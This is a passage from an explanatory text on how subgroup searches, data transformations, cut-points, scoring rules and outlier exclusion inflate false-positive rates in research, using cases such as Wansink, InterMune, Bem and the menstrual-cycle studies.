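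Interaction tests themselves have low power. If the whole-trial estimate has a standard error of s, the standard error is √2 × s for the estimate in each half of the patients and 2s for the difference between the halves. Suppose the treatment works one and a half times as well as average in one half and half as well as average in the other. The difference between the halves is then as large as the average effect, but its standard error is twice as large. A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 29% power to detect this difference, and would need four times as many patients to reach 80%. For a difference half as large, it would need sixteen times as many. Power reaches 80% in the extreme case where one half of the patients gets all the benefit and the other half gets none. A non-significant interaction test is therefore weak evidence that everyone benefits equally.

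A significant difference between subgroups is weak evidence if the analyst picked the subgroup from many. In ISIS-2, the effects of aspirin in the two star-sign groups differ by 37 percentage points. The standard deviation of that difference is about √(13² + 5²) = 14, which gives a z of about 2.7 and a p-value of about .008. But there are 66 ways to choose two star signs out of twelve, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would lower the threshold to .0008.

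The same problem arises with more believable subgroups. In *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials*, Fingerhut, Uranues and colleagues (2024) re-examined their own trial of a patch that surgeons place over the cut end of the pancreas to prevent leaks. Leaks occurred in 36 of 155 patients without the patch and 26 of 160 with it, a non-significant difference (p = .12). Where surgeons had sewn the cut end by hand, the figures were 17 of 65 and 7 of 70 (p = .014). Where they had stapled it, 19 of 90 patients in each group had leaks. The test for an interaction between the patch and the method of closure gave p = .034.

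Fingerhut and colleagues suggested that staples might crush the tissue or keep the patch from touching it, or that the patch might be easier to place over stitches. They judged the effect "probably true" and asked for a new trial to confirm it. Their evidence is weaker than that suggests. They had not planned the subgroup analysis, and the interaction test misses the threshold of .025 that they set to allow for two subgroups. That threshold should probably have allowed for more than two, because they had also set aside about a dozen other characteristics when none showed a significant difference in leaks.

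### Two deliberate searches

Brian Wansink directed Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, which was known for widely reported findings about eating. In 2013 he gave a visiting doctoral student data from an all-you-can-eat Italian buffet that had failed to support the original hypothesis. In emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2018, he told the student to look separately at men, women, lunch guests, dinner guests, people eating alone, pairs, larger groups, those who ordered alcohol, those who ordered soft drinks, those sitting near the buffet and those sitting far from it. Eleven independent groups would give a 43% chance of at least one false positive for each outcome. These groups overlap, which lowers the chance, but the student also had several outcomes to try, which raises it. Investigations later found that the lab had frequently split and reanalysed data until significant effects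 appeared. Journals retracted eighteen of its papers and Wansink resigned, as Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) recount in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*.

The InterMune case led to a criminal conviction. InterMune, an American company, tested its drug Actimmune in 330 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The trial failed on its main outcome, the time until a patient's disease worsened or the patient died. Fewer patients died with the drug than with placebo, but this difference was not significant either (p = .08). The company then ran further analyses and found that the death rate was 70% lower with the drug among the 254 patients with mild to moderate disease (p = .004), a subgroup that the trial's plan had not specified. On 28 August 2002, InterMune announced in a press release that the data demonstrated a survival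 benefit. The release featured the 70% figure prominently but did not disclose that the company had chosen the subgroup after seeing the results.

InterMune then tested the drug in 826 patients with mild to moderate disease. The company stopped the trial in 2007 because the drug showed no benefit. About 15% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 13% on placebo.

In 2009 a federal jury convicted Scott Harkonen, InterMune's chief executive at the time of the press release, of wire fraud but acquitted him of misbranding the drug. He was sentenced to three years' probation, with six months of home confinement, and fined $20,000. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013, and President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The individual numbers in the press release were correct. Harkonen's defenders argued that the government had criminalized a scientific interpretation, while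 prosecutors argued that he had intended to mislead. Whether or not the press release was a crime, a p-value of .004 was not strong evidence after a search of this kind, and the larger trial did not confirm the finding.

### How subgroup claims hold up

Most published subgroup claims lack a significant interaction test. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach and colleagues, 2017) examined 117 such claims from the abstracts of 64 randomised trials. Only 46 claims (39%) were supported by a significant interaction test. Of these 46, the trial researchers had planned 13 in advance and had corrected one for multiple testing. Later trials or pooled analyses retested only five of the 46 and confirmed none. Five findings are too few to give a reliable failure rate. If 45% of such findings were real and retests always detected them, all five would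 still fail about one time in twenty.

Subgroup claims in cancer trials also tend to have low credibility. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, reviewed 379 large trials that tested 4,148 subgroup effects in total. The reports of 65 trials (17%) included interaction tests, and one trial corrected for the number of subgroups. Researchers in 55 trials claimed that the treatment worked differently in different patients, but 29 of these trials' reports included no interaction test. Of the 101 claims made in the 55 trials, Sherry and colleagues rated the credibility of none as high, 7 as moderate, 69 as low and 25 as very low.

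Some of the evidence suggests that researchers searched subgroups for something to report. When a trial had failed on its main outcome, they tested about two more subgroup effects on average than when it had succeeded, and were more likely to claim a subgroup difference without an interaction test. But Sherry and colleagues point out that many researchers run subgroup analyses only to check that a result is consistent. In 85% of the trials, researchers made no claim of a subgroup difference.

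Practice varies between fields and may have improved. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2009) cites a review of surgical trials in which researchers claimed effects for 39 of 54 subgroup hypotheses but reported interaction tests for only three. By contrast, *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* (Rodríguez-Ramallo, Báez-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of heart failure trials in which 70% of claims rested on a significant interaction test. In trials for high blood pressure in the lungs, the paper's own subject, 12 of 13 claims met four or fewer of ten credibility criteria.

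Subgroup claims can also appear after a trial's main report. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* traced the publications from one lung-drug trial. The main report claimed no subgroup effect, but later papers made five strong claims. One paper reported the greatest improvement in lung capacity in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Another reported that the drug reduced repeated worsening in most major disease subgroups, but not in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. A third found better outcomes in patients who received higher doses. This comparison has a different problem, because patients who tolerate a higher dose may be healthier to begin with.

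A follow-up trial is the clearest test of a promising subgroup. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five treatments that showed no significant effect overall but seemed to help some patients. Researchers then ran a second trial of each treatment in the kind of patient it had seemed to help.

| Treatment | Patients who seemed to benefit | Interaction test in the first trial | Second trial |
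|---|---|---|---|
| Piracetam | Treated within 7 hours | Not reported | Stopped early, never published |
| Clomethiazole | Severe strokes | p = .030 | No significant effect in 1,198 patients |
| Surgery for bleeding in the brain | Bleeding near the surface | p = .020 | No significant effect in 601 patients |
| Glyceryl trinitrate | Treated within 6 hours | p = .031 | No significant effect in 1,149 patients |
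| Nerinetide | Not given the clot-dissolving drug alteplase | p = .033 | No significant effect in 850 patients |

Bath and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often such subgroups fail. The three researchers knew of no successful example from an individual stroke trial, however. Four of the five cases had a significant interaction test, but p-values between .02 and .04 are unremarkable after a search through subgroups. The first glyceryl trinitrate trial tested 15 subgroups, which gives a 54% chance of at least one significant interaction if the tests are independent and no real differences exist. The piracetam researchers had planned to divide patients at six hours after the stroke. That cutoff showed no benefit, so they changed it to seven hours, where the benefit was still not significant (p = .07).

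A failed follow-up does not always rule out a subgroup effect. The combined data on bleeding near the surface still lean towards a benefit from surgery. The odds of a poor outcome with surgery are 0.78 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.00). The second trial was smaller than the first and could have missed an effect of that size.

### When effects really differ

Banning subgroup analysis would be a mistake, because an average can hide both harm and benefit. If a drug raises the health scores of 80% of patients by 5 points and lowers those of the other 20% by 10 points, the average gain is 2 points, and a doctor who knows only that average and prescribes the drug to everyone will harm one patient in five.

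Some subgroups have proved useful. Drugs such as pembrolizumab help the immune system attack tumours by blocking the action of a protein called PD-L1. An early study found that pembrolizumab worked best in lung cancer patients whose tumours carried the protein on at least half of their cells. Ninomiya, Miura and colleagues (2025) write in *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* that many later studies have consistently supported this cut-off.

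The same protein was central to a much harder decision about durvalumab, another drug of this type. In the PACIFIC trial, the death rate among patients with PD-L1 on at least 1% of tumour cells was about half as high with the drug as without it (hazard ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.77). Among patients below 1%, it was higher with the drug (1.36, 0.79 to 2.34). The European Medicines Agency approved the drug only for patients at or above 1%. Ninomiya and colleagues object that the agency requested the analysis after the fact, and that the trial had not required PD-L1 measurements, so the treatment groups below 1% were poorly balanced. Yet an interaction test on the published figures gives a p-value of about .005, and the biology is plausible. The restriction spares patients below 1% a useless or harmful drug if the difference is real, but denies them one that could extend their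 lives if it is due to chance.

Researchers disagree about whether to analyse subgroups in trials that found no overall effect. Bath and colleagues report that some methodologists would not, since a significant difference in a subgroup probably reflects chance. Others would analyse them to find a hypothesis to test in a second trial. The second approach loses less information, provided that nobody treats patients based on the first trial alone. Statisticians can also reduce exaggerated differences between subgroups by using hierarchical models, which pull subgroup estimates towards the overall result.

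### Judging a subgroup claim

Sherry and colleagues based their ratings on ICEMAN, an instrument for judging whether a treatment's effect really varies between patients. For randomised trials it has five core questions, the first three of which also appear in *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference?
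- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation?
- Did the researchers test only a few characteristics?
- If the characteristic is a continuous measure such as age, did they avoid an arbitrary cut-off?

On the third question, ICEMAN treats chance as an unlikely explanation only if the interaction p-value is .005 or less. Only five of the 101 cancer claims had an interaction p-value of .01 or less. Sun and colleagues add that the characteristic that defines a subgroup should be measured before randomisation, since the treatment can change anything measured later. Bath and colleagues want researchers to explain both why one group benefits and why the others do not. Nobody had explained why clomethiazole should help in severe strokes but possibly do harm in mild ones.

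Ninomiya and colleagues, who wrote rules for Japanese lung cancer guidelines, are more lenient about the interaction test and accept p-values up to .15 because the test has low power. But they also require a significant benefit in the whole trial, which would have excluded all five stroke subgroups and InterMune's patients. This requirement guards well against researchers trying to rescue a failed trial, though it also excludes a treatment whose benefit to some patients is cancelled out by harm to others. Only a second trial would be convincing evidence for such a treatment.

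Under CONSORT 2025, which covers reporting rather than methods of analysis, researchers should report any subgroup analyses they performed and clearly separate those they planned from those they added later. According to Hopewell and colleagues, they should state which subgroups they examined, why, how they defined them and how many they had planned. They should report an interaction as an estimated difference between effects, with a confidence interval, and not only as a p-value. They should not choose cut-offs to get a significant result, and for a measure such as age it is better to model how the effect changes across the whole range.

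Readers need to see a trial's protocol, the document that sets out its design in advance, to check whether an analysis was planned. Under CONSORT 2025, researchers should say where to find it. Rodríguez-Ramallo and colleagues could obtain protocols for 8 of the 30 trials they reviewed, and all eight differed from the published articles. Six articles reported fewer subgroup analyses than were planned in the protocol. The other two included analyses that were not in the protocol but described them as planned.

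## How can transforming, grouping or excluding data produce a result?

An analyst can also keep the same people and control variables but change the measurements. They might take the logarithm of incomes, group blood test results into "high" and "low", or exclude an unusually slow response. Each of these steps has legitimate uses but can also change the result.

### Changing the scale

Whether an effect differs between two groups can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose that noise raises the time younger people need for a task from 10 to 20 minutes, and the time older people need from 20 to 40 minutes. (To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a group takes the same time.)

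| Scale | Younger people | Older people | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 10 to 20 (+10) | 20 to 40 (+20) | Older people |
| Logarithm of minutes | 2.30 to 3.00 (+0.69) | 3.00 to 3.69 (+0.69) | Neither |
| Tasks per hour | 6 to 3 (−3) | 3 to 1.5 (−1.5) | Younger people |

The interaction disappears after taking logarithms because equal ratios become equal differences. Both log 20 − log 10 and log 40 − log 20 equal log 2. Taking logarithms can also create an interaction. If the older group had gone from 20 to 30 minutes, noise would have added 10 minutes in both groups, but it would have raised the older group's time by only half while doubling the other group's.

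A claim that noise affects older people more is therefore incomplete unless it states the scale. An employer who pays by the hour cares about the extra minutes, while a psychologist who thinks that noise slows every mental step by the same proportion should compare ratios. The scale matters less when the effects run in opposite directions. If noise slowed younger people and sped up older people, the difference would remain under any transformation that preserves the order of the values.

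Florian Jaeger complains in *Analysis tips for types of data we frequently work with in the lab* that many reaction-time studies "proudly report" a larger effect in whichever condition has the slower responses. Jaeger argues that such interactions may be spurious because reaction times have a lower limit and their logarithms or reciprocals are closer to a normal distribution than the raw times.

Changing the scale of a variable can also produce an association where none exists. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated a researcher who tries a logarithm, a reciprocal and a square root on the outcome, the predictor or both, and the false-positive rate rose above 25%. The rate was much lower if the researcher transformed the data only after a test had shown that the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted values, were not normally distributed. But the simulated data were normal, so the test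 seldom found this. Real measurements are often skewed, so the same rule would allow far more transformations.

### Logarithms of data that contain zeros

Economists like logarithms because a small difference in logs is roughly a percentage difference. But zero has no logarithm, so when some people earn nothing, researchers commonly use log(1 + Y), where Y is income, or the similar inverse hyperbolic sine, log(Y + √(1 + Y²)). Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, proved that if a treatment changes the share of people with a zero, its average effect on such a scale can be made any size by changing the units of Y.

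Suppose a training programme moves one person in ten from no income to 1,000 dollars and changes nobody else's income. If the researcher measures income in dollars, the average effect on log(1 + income) is one tenth of log(1 + 1,000), or 0.69.

| Unit of income | New income of the person who gains | Average effect on log(1 + Y) | The effect read as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 100,000 | 1.15 | 216% |
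| Dollars | 1,000 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Thousands of dollars | 1 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Millions of dollars | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

None of these percentages is correct, because a rise from zero has no percentage. For people with an income either way, switching from dollars to cents hardly matters, since the factor of 100 cancels out of the ratio. For someone who starts at zero there is nothing to cancel it, and the switch adds log 100, or about 4.6. When the non-zero values are large, multiplying them by a factor a therefore changes the average effect by about

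log(a) × change in the share of people with a non-zero outcome

Here that is 4.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, the difference between the first two rows of the table. Replacing the 1 in log(1 + Y) with another constant has the same effect, because log(1 + 100Y) equals log(0.01 + Y) plus a number that is the same for everyone.

The unit of measurement can even determine the sign of the average effect. Suppose that among ten people, a programme raises one person's Y from 0 to 1,000 dollars, lowers another's from 10,000 to 5,000 dollars, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average effect on log(1 + Y) is +0.62 if Y is measured in dollars but −0.02 if it is measured in tens of thousands of dollars.

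The choice of units gives a researcher less control over statistical significance than over the size of the effect. When income is measured in very large units, log(1 + Y) is almost the same as Y, so the test approaches an ordinary test of average income. With very small units, it approaches a test of whether the treatment changes the share of people with any income. If either test is significant, a researcher can find a unit that makes the logarithmic result significant too.

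Chen and Roth found 17 papers published in the *American Economic Review* since 2018 that estimated effects on the inverse hyperbolic sine of an outcome. Ten of the 17 explicitly interpreted the results as percentage changes or elasticities. Chen and Roth were able to rerun ten of the 17 papers with each outcome multiplied by 100, as if converting dollars to cents. The estimate changed by more than 100% in five papers and by less than 10% in three, where the treatment had almost no effect on the share of zeros. In a South African trial that gave people certified test results, the estimate rose from 0.20 to 0.45. The treatment had raised the share of people with a non-zero outcome by 5.5 percentage points, and multiplying 0.055 by 4.6, the natural log of 100, gives 0.25, which accounts for the whole change. The economists may simply have used whatever units their data came in, but a reader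 who takes 0.20 to mean "about 20%" is still misled.

A cleverer transformation would not help. Chen and Roth proved that, with zeros in the data, no measure of an effect can be an average of individual effects, be independent of units and be calculable without assumptions about how each person would have fared in the other group. Researchers have to give up one of these properties, and Chen and Roth advise choosing according to the question:

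- **A percentage.** Researchers can divide the average effect by the average in the comparison group, usually with a method called Poisson regression. The training programme adds 100 dollars per person on average, which is 5% if the average without it is 2,000 dollars, in any unit. But large incomes can dominate this figure. Giving every American 100 dollars and giving Elon Musk 35 billion would produce about the same percentage.
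- **More weight on gains by the poor.** Researchers can state how much a rise from 0 to 1 is worth compared with a percentage rise for someone who already has an income. Readers can then disagree with a visible number.
- **Finding work versus earning more.** Researchers can report the effect on the share of people with any income, and separately a range of possible effects for people who would have an income either way.

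### Splitting a measurement at a favourable point

Doctors often want to sort patients into high and low risk, so cancer researchers look for a level of some tumour marker above which patients die sooner. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, describes a popular method in which the researcher tries each observed value of the marker as a cut-point, tests whether survival differs between patients above and below it, and reports the cut-point with the lowest p-value as "optimal".

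If the marker is unrelated to survival, this procedure still finds a significant difference about 40% of the time. Even with many more than ten cut-points, the rate is no higher than for ten independent tests, because neighbouring cut-points put nearly all patients in the same groups.

According to Altman, a p-value of .002 from such a search is equivalent to a genuine .05. The corrected values in Altman's letter match an approximation that works for small p-values when the search leaves at least a tenth of the patients on each side:

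corrected p ≈ −1.63 × p × (1 + 2.35 × ln p)

Altman looked quickly through a few recent issues of the *British Journal of Cancer* and found three studies that had used the method or probably had. One reported p-values of .0224 and .0028 for two markers in breast cancer, which become .29 and .06 after correction. Its researchers then entered both markers, split at the chosen points, into a regression with established risk factors. Only the second marker was significant, and they concluded that it was the strongest predictor. The comparison was unfair because they had searched for the best version of the markers but not of the other factors.

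An earlier study linked the gene *TMEM164* to survival in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, by dividing patients at an unspecified threshold of the gene's activity. Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026), in *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, instead analysed the gene's activity as a continuous measure in three groups of patients, 277 of whom had died. They found no reproducible association with survival (pooled hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.61). When they searched the same data for an optimal threshold, the death rate was 1.83 times as high in one group as in the other (p = .004). This difference was no longer significant after they corrected for the search.

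Splitting a measurement produces far fewer false positives when the researcher considers only a few standard splits. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated a choice among leaving a predictor continuous, splitting it at the median, splitting it into thirds, and comparing only the top and bottom thirds, and found a false-positive rate of about 10%. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, accepts standard splits, such as groups of equal size, because a researcher can specify them without examining the data.

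Data-driven cut-points also make studies harder to combine. Altman's 1998 letter cites a pooled analysis of 11 studies of cathepsin D, another breast cancer marker, in which the cut-points ranged from 24 to 78 units. A patient with a level of 50 would count as high in some of these studies and low in others.

### Choosing a scoring rule

Many psychological measurements have no natural unit at all, so researchers have to turn responses into a score. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. In the eighth, 100 participants recalled words from a list and only afterwards practised some of them. Bem reported that they had recalled more of the words they would later practise. The score for each participant was

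(practised words recalled − other words recalled) × (practised words recalled + other words recalled)

Someone who recalled 11 practised words and 9 others would score 2 × 20 = 40, while someone who recalled 6 and 4 would score 2 × 10 = 20, although the simple difference is 2 for both. Weighting the difference by the total number of words recalled is defensible, since a person who recalls more words provides more information, but using the unweighted difference is also defensible.

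Galak, LeBoeuf, Nelson and Simmons reanalysed the experiment with the simple difference, as the blog post *Using degrees of freedom to change the past for fun and profit* recounts. Bem's weighted score had given p = .03, and the simple difference gave p = .14. But these two figures differ in more than the scoring rule. Bem used a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction as evidence against chance, while the reanalysis used a two-tailed test, which counts both directions. For a result in the predicted direction, the two-tailed p-value is twice the one-tailed one, so the four combinations are as follows:

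| | One-tailed | Two-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | .03 | .06 |
| Simple difference | .07 | .14 |

The p-value rises from .03 to .14. Using a two-tailed test doubles it, and changing the scoring rule multiplies it by about 2.3. The result is significant only with both the weighted score and the one-tailed test.

Bem justified the one-tailed test by citing an early hypothesis about the direction of the effect. Such a test has a false-positive rate of 5% only if the researcher would treat a result in the other direction as a failure. According to the blog post, parapsychologists sometimes interpret scores below chance as "psi-missing", a separate paranormal effect. A researcher who would report an effect in either direction with a one-tailed p-value below .05 has a false-positive rate of 10%.

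The scoring rule does not explain all of Bem's findings, because the effect in his ninth experiment was significant with either score. Galak and colleagues then ran six replications with 820 participants in total, and none showed a significant effect. They reported the simple difference as well, but used Bem's published formula for the main analysis, so they could not choose a formula that suited their data.

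The Competitive Reaction Time Task, a laboratory measure of aggression, leaves researchers even more choices. Participants believe they are competing against another person and choose the loudness and length of a noise blast their opponent will hear. Researchers can score loudness, duration or a combination, and they can use the first round, all rounds or only the loudest blasts. According to Stefan and Schönbrodt, Elson and colleagues compared such scoring rules and found large differences in p-values and effect sizes. A study of whether violent games make people aggressive could therefore reach different conclusions from the same data, depending on the scoring rule.

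Researchers can also exclude questions from a questionnaire. SPSS, a statistics program common in the social sciences, can show how consistent a scale would be if each question were removed in turn. A researcher can then drop questions that fit poorly and test the hypothesis again. In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, false positives increased drastically as the researcher dropped more questions. They also cite a simulation by Michael Ingre in which different versions of two scales, combined with five regression models, produced false-positive rates of up to 97%.

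### Excluding outliers

An outlier is a value far from the rest of the data, and a single one can hide or create a significant result. Suppose two groups of 20 people each press a button once in response to a signal. In one group, the average reaction time is 540 milliseconds. In the other, 19 people average 500 milliseconds and one person takes 1,100. Apart from that person, the standard deviation in each group is 60 milliseconds. With everyone included, the groups differ by only 10 milliseconds and t is 0.3. Without the slow person, the difference is 40 milliseconds and t is 2.1, which is significant. Excluding that person widens the gap between the averages and shrinks the standard error from 35 to 19 milliseconds.

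Simmons and colleagues checked articles for reaction-time cut-offs and found cut-offs of 1,000 and 1,200 milliseconds. The first would exclude someone with a reaction time of 1,100 milliseconds, but the second would not. Other researchers had removed the slowest 2.5% or 10%, times more than 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations above the average, or times more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for the same condition.

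There is no single correct cut-off for excluding reaction times. *Estimating the proportions and latencies of reaction time outliers* found that the times of valid responses overlap with those that reflect something else, such as a lapse of attention, so any cut-off based on time alone will remove some valid responses, keep some invalid ones, or both. For one typical distribution, the common cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations would remove about 3% of responses, when about 1% seemed more appropriate.

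Excluding outliers can raise the false-positive rate even if the researcher follows one fixed rule. If measurements are normally distributed and the researcher removes everything more than 2 standard deviations from each group's average, the standard deviation of what remains is 12% too small. The usual t-test then understates how much the averages vary by chance, and in large samples its false-positive rate is about 11%. Skewed data can make this worse. Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*, simulated t-tests on the kinds of scores psychologists get from tests and questionnaires. Automatic removal led to rates as high as 20%, according to Karch's (2024) summary in *Outliers may not be automatically removed*.

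When Bakker and Wicherts let the simulated researcher choose a threshold of 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations after seeing the results, the false-positive rate rose further and reached 45%, mostly in skewed data. Stefan and Schönbrodt instead used a regression on normally distributed data and gave the researcher up to 12 methods of detecting outliers, each with adjustable thresholds. Using all 12 produced a false-positive rate of almost 30%.

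*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that trying several exclusion rules also makes real effects easier to detect. But part of that gain comes from understating the uncertainty. In one of Karch's simulations with skewed data, removing outliers raised the chance of detecting a real difference from 55% to 95%, even though it made the difference look 11% smaller than it was.

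Researchers must also decide whether to look for outliers in each experimental condition separately or in all the data together. André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found both practices in recent psychology papers and showed that exclusion within conditions can raise the false-positive rate to 43%. Using a separate threshold for each condition effectively assumes that the groups differ before testing whether they do. If chance puts more high values in one group, a single threshold for all the data removes the highest values from either group, which reduces the chance difference. With separate thresholds, the group with the higher average has a higher threshold, so more of its high values stay in the analysis.

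André recommended exclusion rules that do not depend on the hypothesis, such as a common threshold for all conditions. But Karch showed that a common threshold makes real differences between groups look smaller. It removes mainly low values from the lower group and high values from the higher one, which pulls their averages together. With a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations, 250 observations and a threshold of 2 standard deviations, the estimated difference was 18% too small, and only 56% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. A common threshold can also create false positives when the groups have the same average but different spreads. In one such case with skewed data, Karch found a false positive rate of 61%.

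*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a published reply to André, defends separate thresholds for each condition when a common one would worsen selection bias. *Sequential reaching in older adults* (2026) set a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations in advance and applied it within each condition to reflect how much responses varied there. Setting it in advance kept the researchers from choosing it based on its result, but did not address André's objection to separate thresholds.

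Readers often cannot tell whether researchers excluded data. In *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors and Quality of Psychological Research*, Bakker and Wicherts (2014) compared sample sizes with the degrees of freedom of the t-tests, which show how many observations each test used. The two did not match in 41% of the articles that reported no exclusions. Missing answers could explain some of these mismatches. Bakker and Wicherts found no sign that articles reporting exclusions had weaker evidence than the others, but undisclosed exclusions in those other articles may have hidden a difference.

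### Good reasons and convenient ones

The best reason for removing a value is evidence that it is wrong. Karch distinguishes erroneous values, caused by a broken device, a typing mistake or a misunderstood instruction, from outliers, which are just far from the other values. An age of 32 mistyped as 23 is an error that no outlier rule will catch, while a true height of 2.1 metres is an outlier but not an error. Researchers should correct or delete errors, but Karch, like Bakker and Wicherts, recommends keeping the remaining outliers and using a test that works well despite them. The Yuen–Welch test, for example, ignores a fixed share of the most extreme values in each group and allows for this when estimating the uncertainty. Tests based on ranks also work well, though Karch warns that they do not compare averages.

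Evidence of an error should come from outside the analysis. *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data* recommends independent corroboration where possible, such as an experimenter noticing that a participant was not following the instructions. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* advises researchers to define exclusion criteria beforehand and, if possible, to apply them without knowing which group an animal belongs to. These precautions do not prevent every bias. If a stroke treatment kills the animals with the worst brain damage, the survivors will have less damage on average, and the treatment will look beneficial.

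A good reason for a transformation comes from the research question or from how the quantity behaves. If prices tend to change by percentages, logarithms suit them whatever the p-value. The same reason should apply to similar data elsewhere in the study, so a researcher who takes logarithms of reaction times in one experiment but not in the next needs to explain the difference. Exclusions can show a similar warning sign. Stefan and Schönbrodt mention that critics have often caught the same research teams using different inclusion rules to test closely related hypotheses.

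Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers who exclude observations should also report the results with those observations included. In the reaction-time example, readers would see a t of 0.3 beside the t of 2.1 and learn that the finding depends on excluding one person. They could then ask whether the researchers had any reason to exclude that person other than the reaction time of 1,100 milliseconds.

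## Does the way an analysis was chosen matter if only one was run?

In the reaction-time example, a researcher might have run only one test. They could have looked at a plot, noticed one person far slower than everyone else, excluded that person and got a t of 2.1, without ever calculating the t of 0.3. They would have hidden nothing. But if the slow person had been in the other group and had widened the gap between the groups, the same researcher might have considered the response ordinary and kept it.

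Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that such a p-value is misleading even though nobody searched for it. They distinguish four procedures. In their notation, y stands for the data, T for the test statistic (such as t) and φ, the Greek letter phi, for the analysis choices:

- T(y): there is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
- T(y; φ): there are several possible tests, and the researcher chooses one before seeing the data.
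- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one if the data had been different.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best result.

Gelman and Loken write T(y; φ(y)) for a single test whose choice depends on the data, and they believe that many researchers run such tests. When told so, these researchers think they are being accused of searching for the best result. They truthfully deny it, but also imply that they chose their test in advance.

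### How one test can have the error rate of two

A p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other samples that chance could have produced. Suppose that a treatment has no effect, and a researcher plots the results for equal numbers of men and women. The effect looks larger in women, so the researcher tests only the women, but would have tested only the men if the effect had looked larger in them. If the standard errors are equal, the larger effect always has the smaller p-value. The single test is therefore significant in the same samples as a search that tests both groups and reports the smaller p-value. At the 5% significance level, both procedures have a false-positive rate of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

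In general, the false-positive rate is the sum, over all the options φ, of

Pr(the researcher chooses φ, and T(y; φ) is significant)

If the choice is unrelated to whether the chosen test will be significant, the false-positive rate is still 5%. For example, a researcher in a randomised experiment could look at all the reaction times with the group labels hidden, decide to take logarithms, and then run a valid test. Gelman (2014) writes that analyses contingent on the data "invalidate p-values", but this is true only when the choice depends on the result.

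In *Monkey butts, menstrual cycles, sex, and the color pink*, the anthropologist Ed Hagen (2015) uses a die that comes up three twice in a row to show why the way an analysis was chosen matters even if only one was run. If someone suspected beforehand that the die favoured threes, the probability of this result with a fair die is 1/36, or about .03. If they thought of threes only after seeing the rolls, two ones or two sixes would have made them just as suspicious, so the relevant probability is that of rolling any double, which is 6/36, or about .17.

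For most studies, nobody can observe what the researcher would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticise people for analyses they never ran. They reply that anyone who uses a p-value is already reasoning about data that never occurred. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values says that readers must know how many analyses researchers ran, and which ones. Gelman (2016) agrees but argues that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run on other data.

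### Two studies of the menstrual cycle

Two 2013 studies in the same journal illustrate some of the options. In *Women Are More Likely to Wear Red or Pink at Peak Fertility*, Beall and Tracy (2013) asked 100 women online and 24 students what colour their shirt was and the date of their last period. Kristina Durante and colleagues asked women about the 2012 US presidential election. Both teams questioned each woman once and compared women at different points in the menstrual cycle.

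| | Shirt colour | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Days counted as fertile | 6–14 | 7–14 |
| Days used for comparison | 0–5 and 15–28 | 17–25 |
| Days excluded | None | 1–6, 15–16 and 26–28 |
| Main finding | More red and pink on fertile days | Opposite shifts in single women and women in relationships |

The shirt study reported a main effect, an effect across the whole sample, while the voting study reported an interaction, an effect that differed between groups. Among women in relationships, 40% of those on fertile days supported Mitt Romney, against 23% of those on other days, while single women on fertile days leaned more towards Barack Obama. Gelman and Loken point out that either team could have used the other's approach. If many women had worn red on days 0–5, Beall and Tracy could have dropped those days and cited earlier research that did the same. If only the students had shown the pattern,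 Beall and Tracy could have explained that by age.

Tracy and Beall rejected this criticism in a reply, which Gelman published in full in *Response by Jessica Tracy and Alec Beall to my critique* (2013). They said they had run the studies to test one hypothesis, drawn from earlier work, including one of their own papers. They had combined red and pink because pink is light red. They had chosen days 6–14 before running any analysis, following many previous studies, and had reported in endnotes the results without the more debatable exclusions. They added that a significant result for any other colour would have counted against their hypothesis.

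Gelman and Loken accepted that Beall and Tracy had not searched through analyses for a favourable result, but replied that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. "Fertile women wear reddish clothes" could mean red, pink or both, in students, older women or everyone, on any of several sets of days. A difference in red alone or in pink alone would have supported the theory. Gelman added that the theory could even have explained fertile women wearing more white and grey, because these bland colours set off a pink face. That example is less convincing, since Beall and Tracy had said that such a result would refute their theory.

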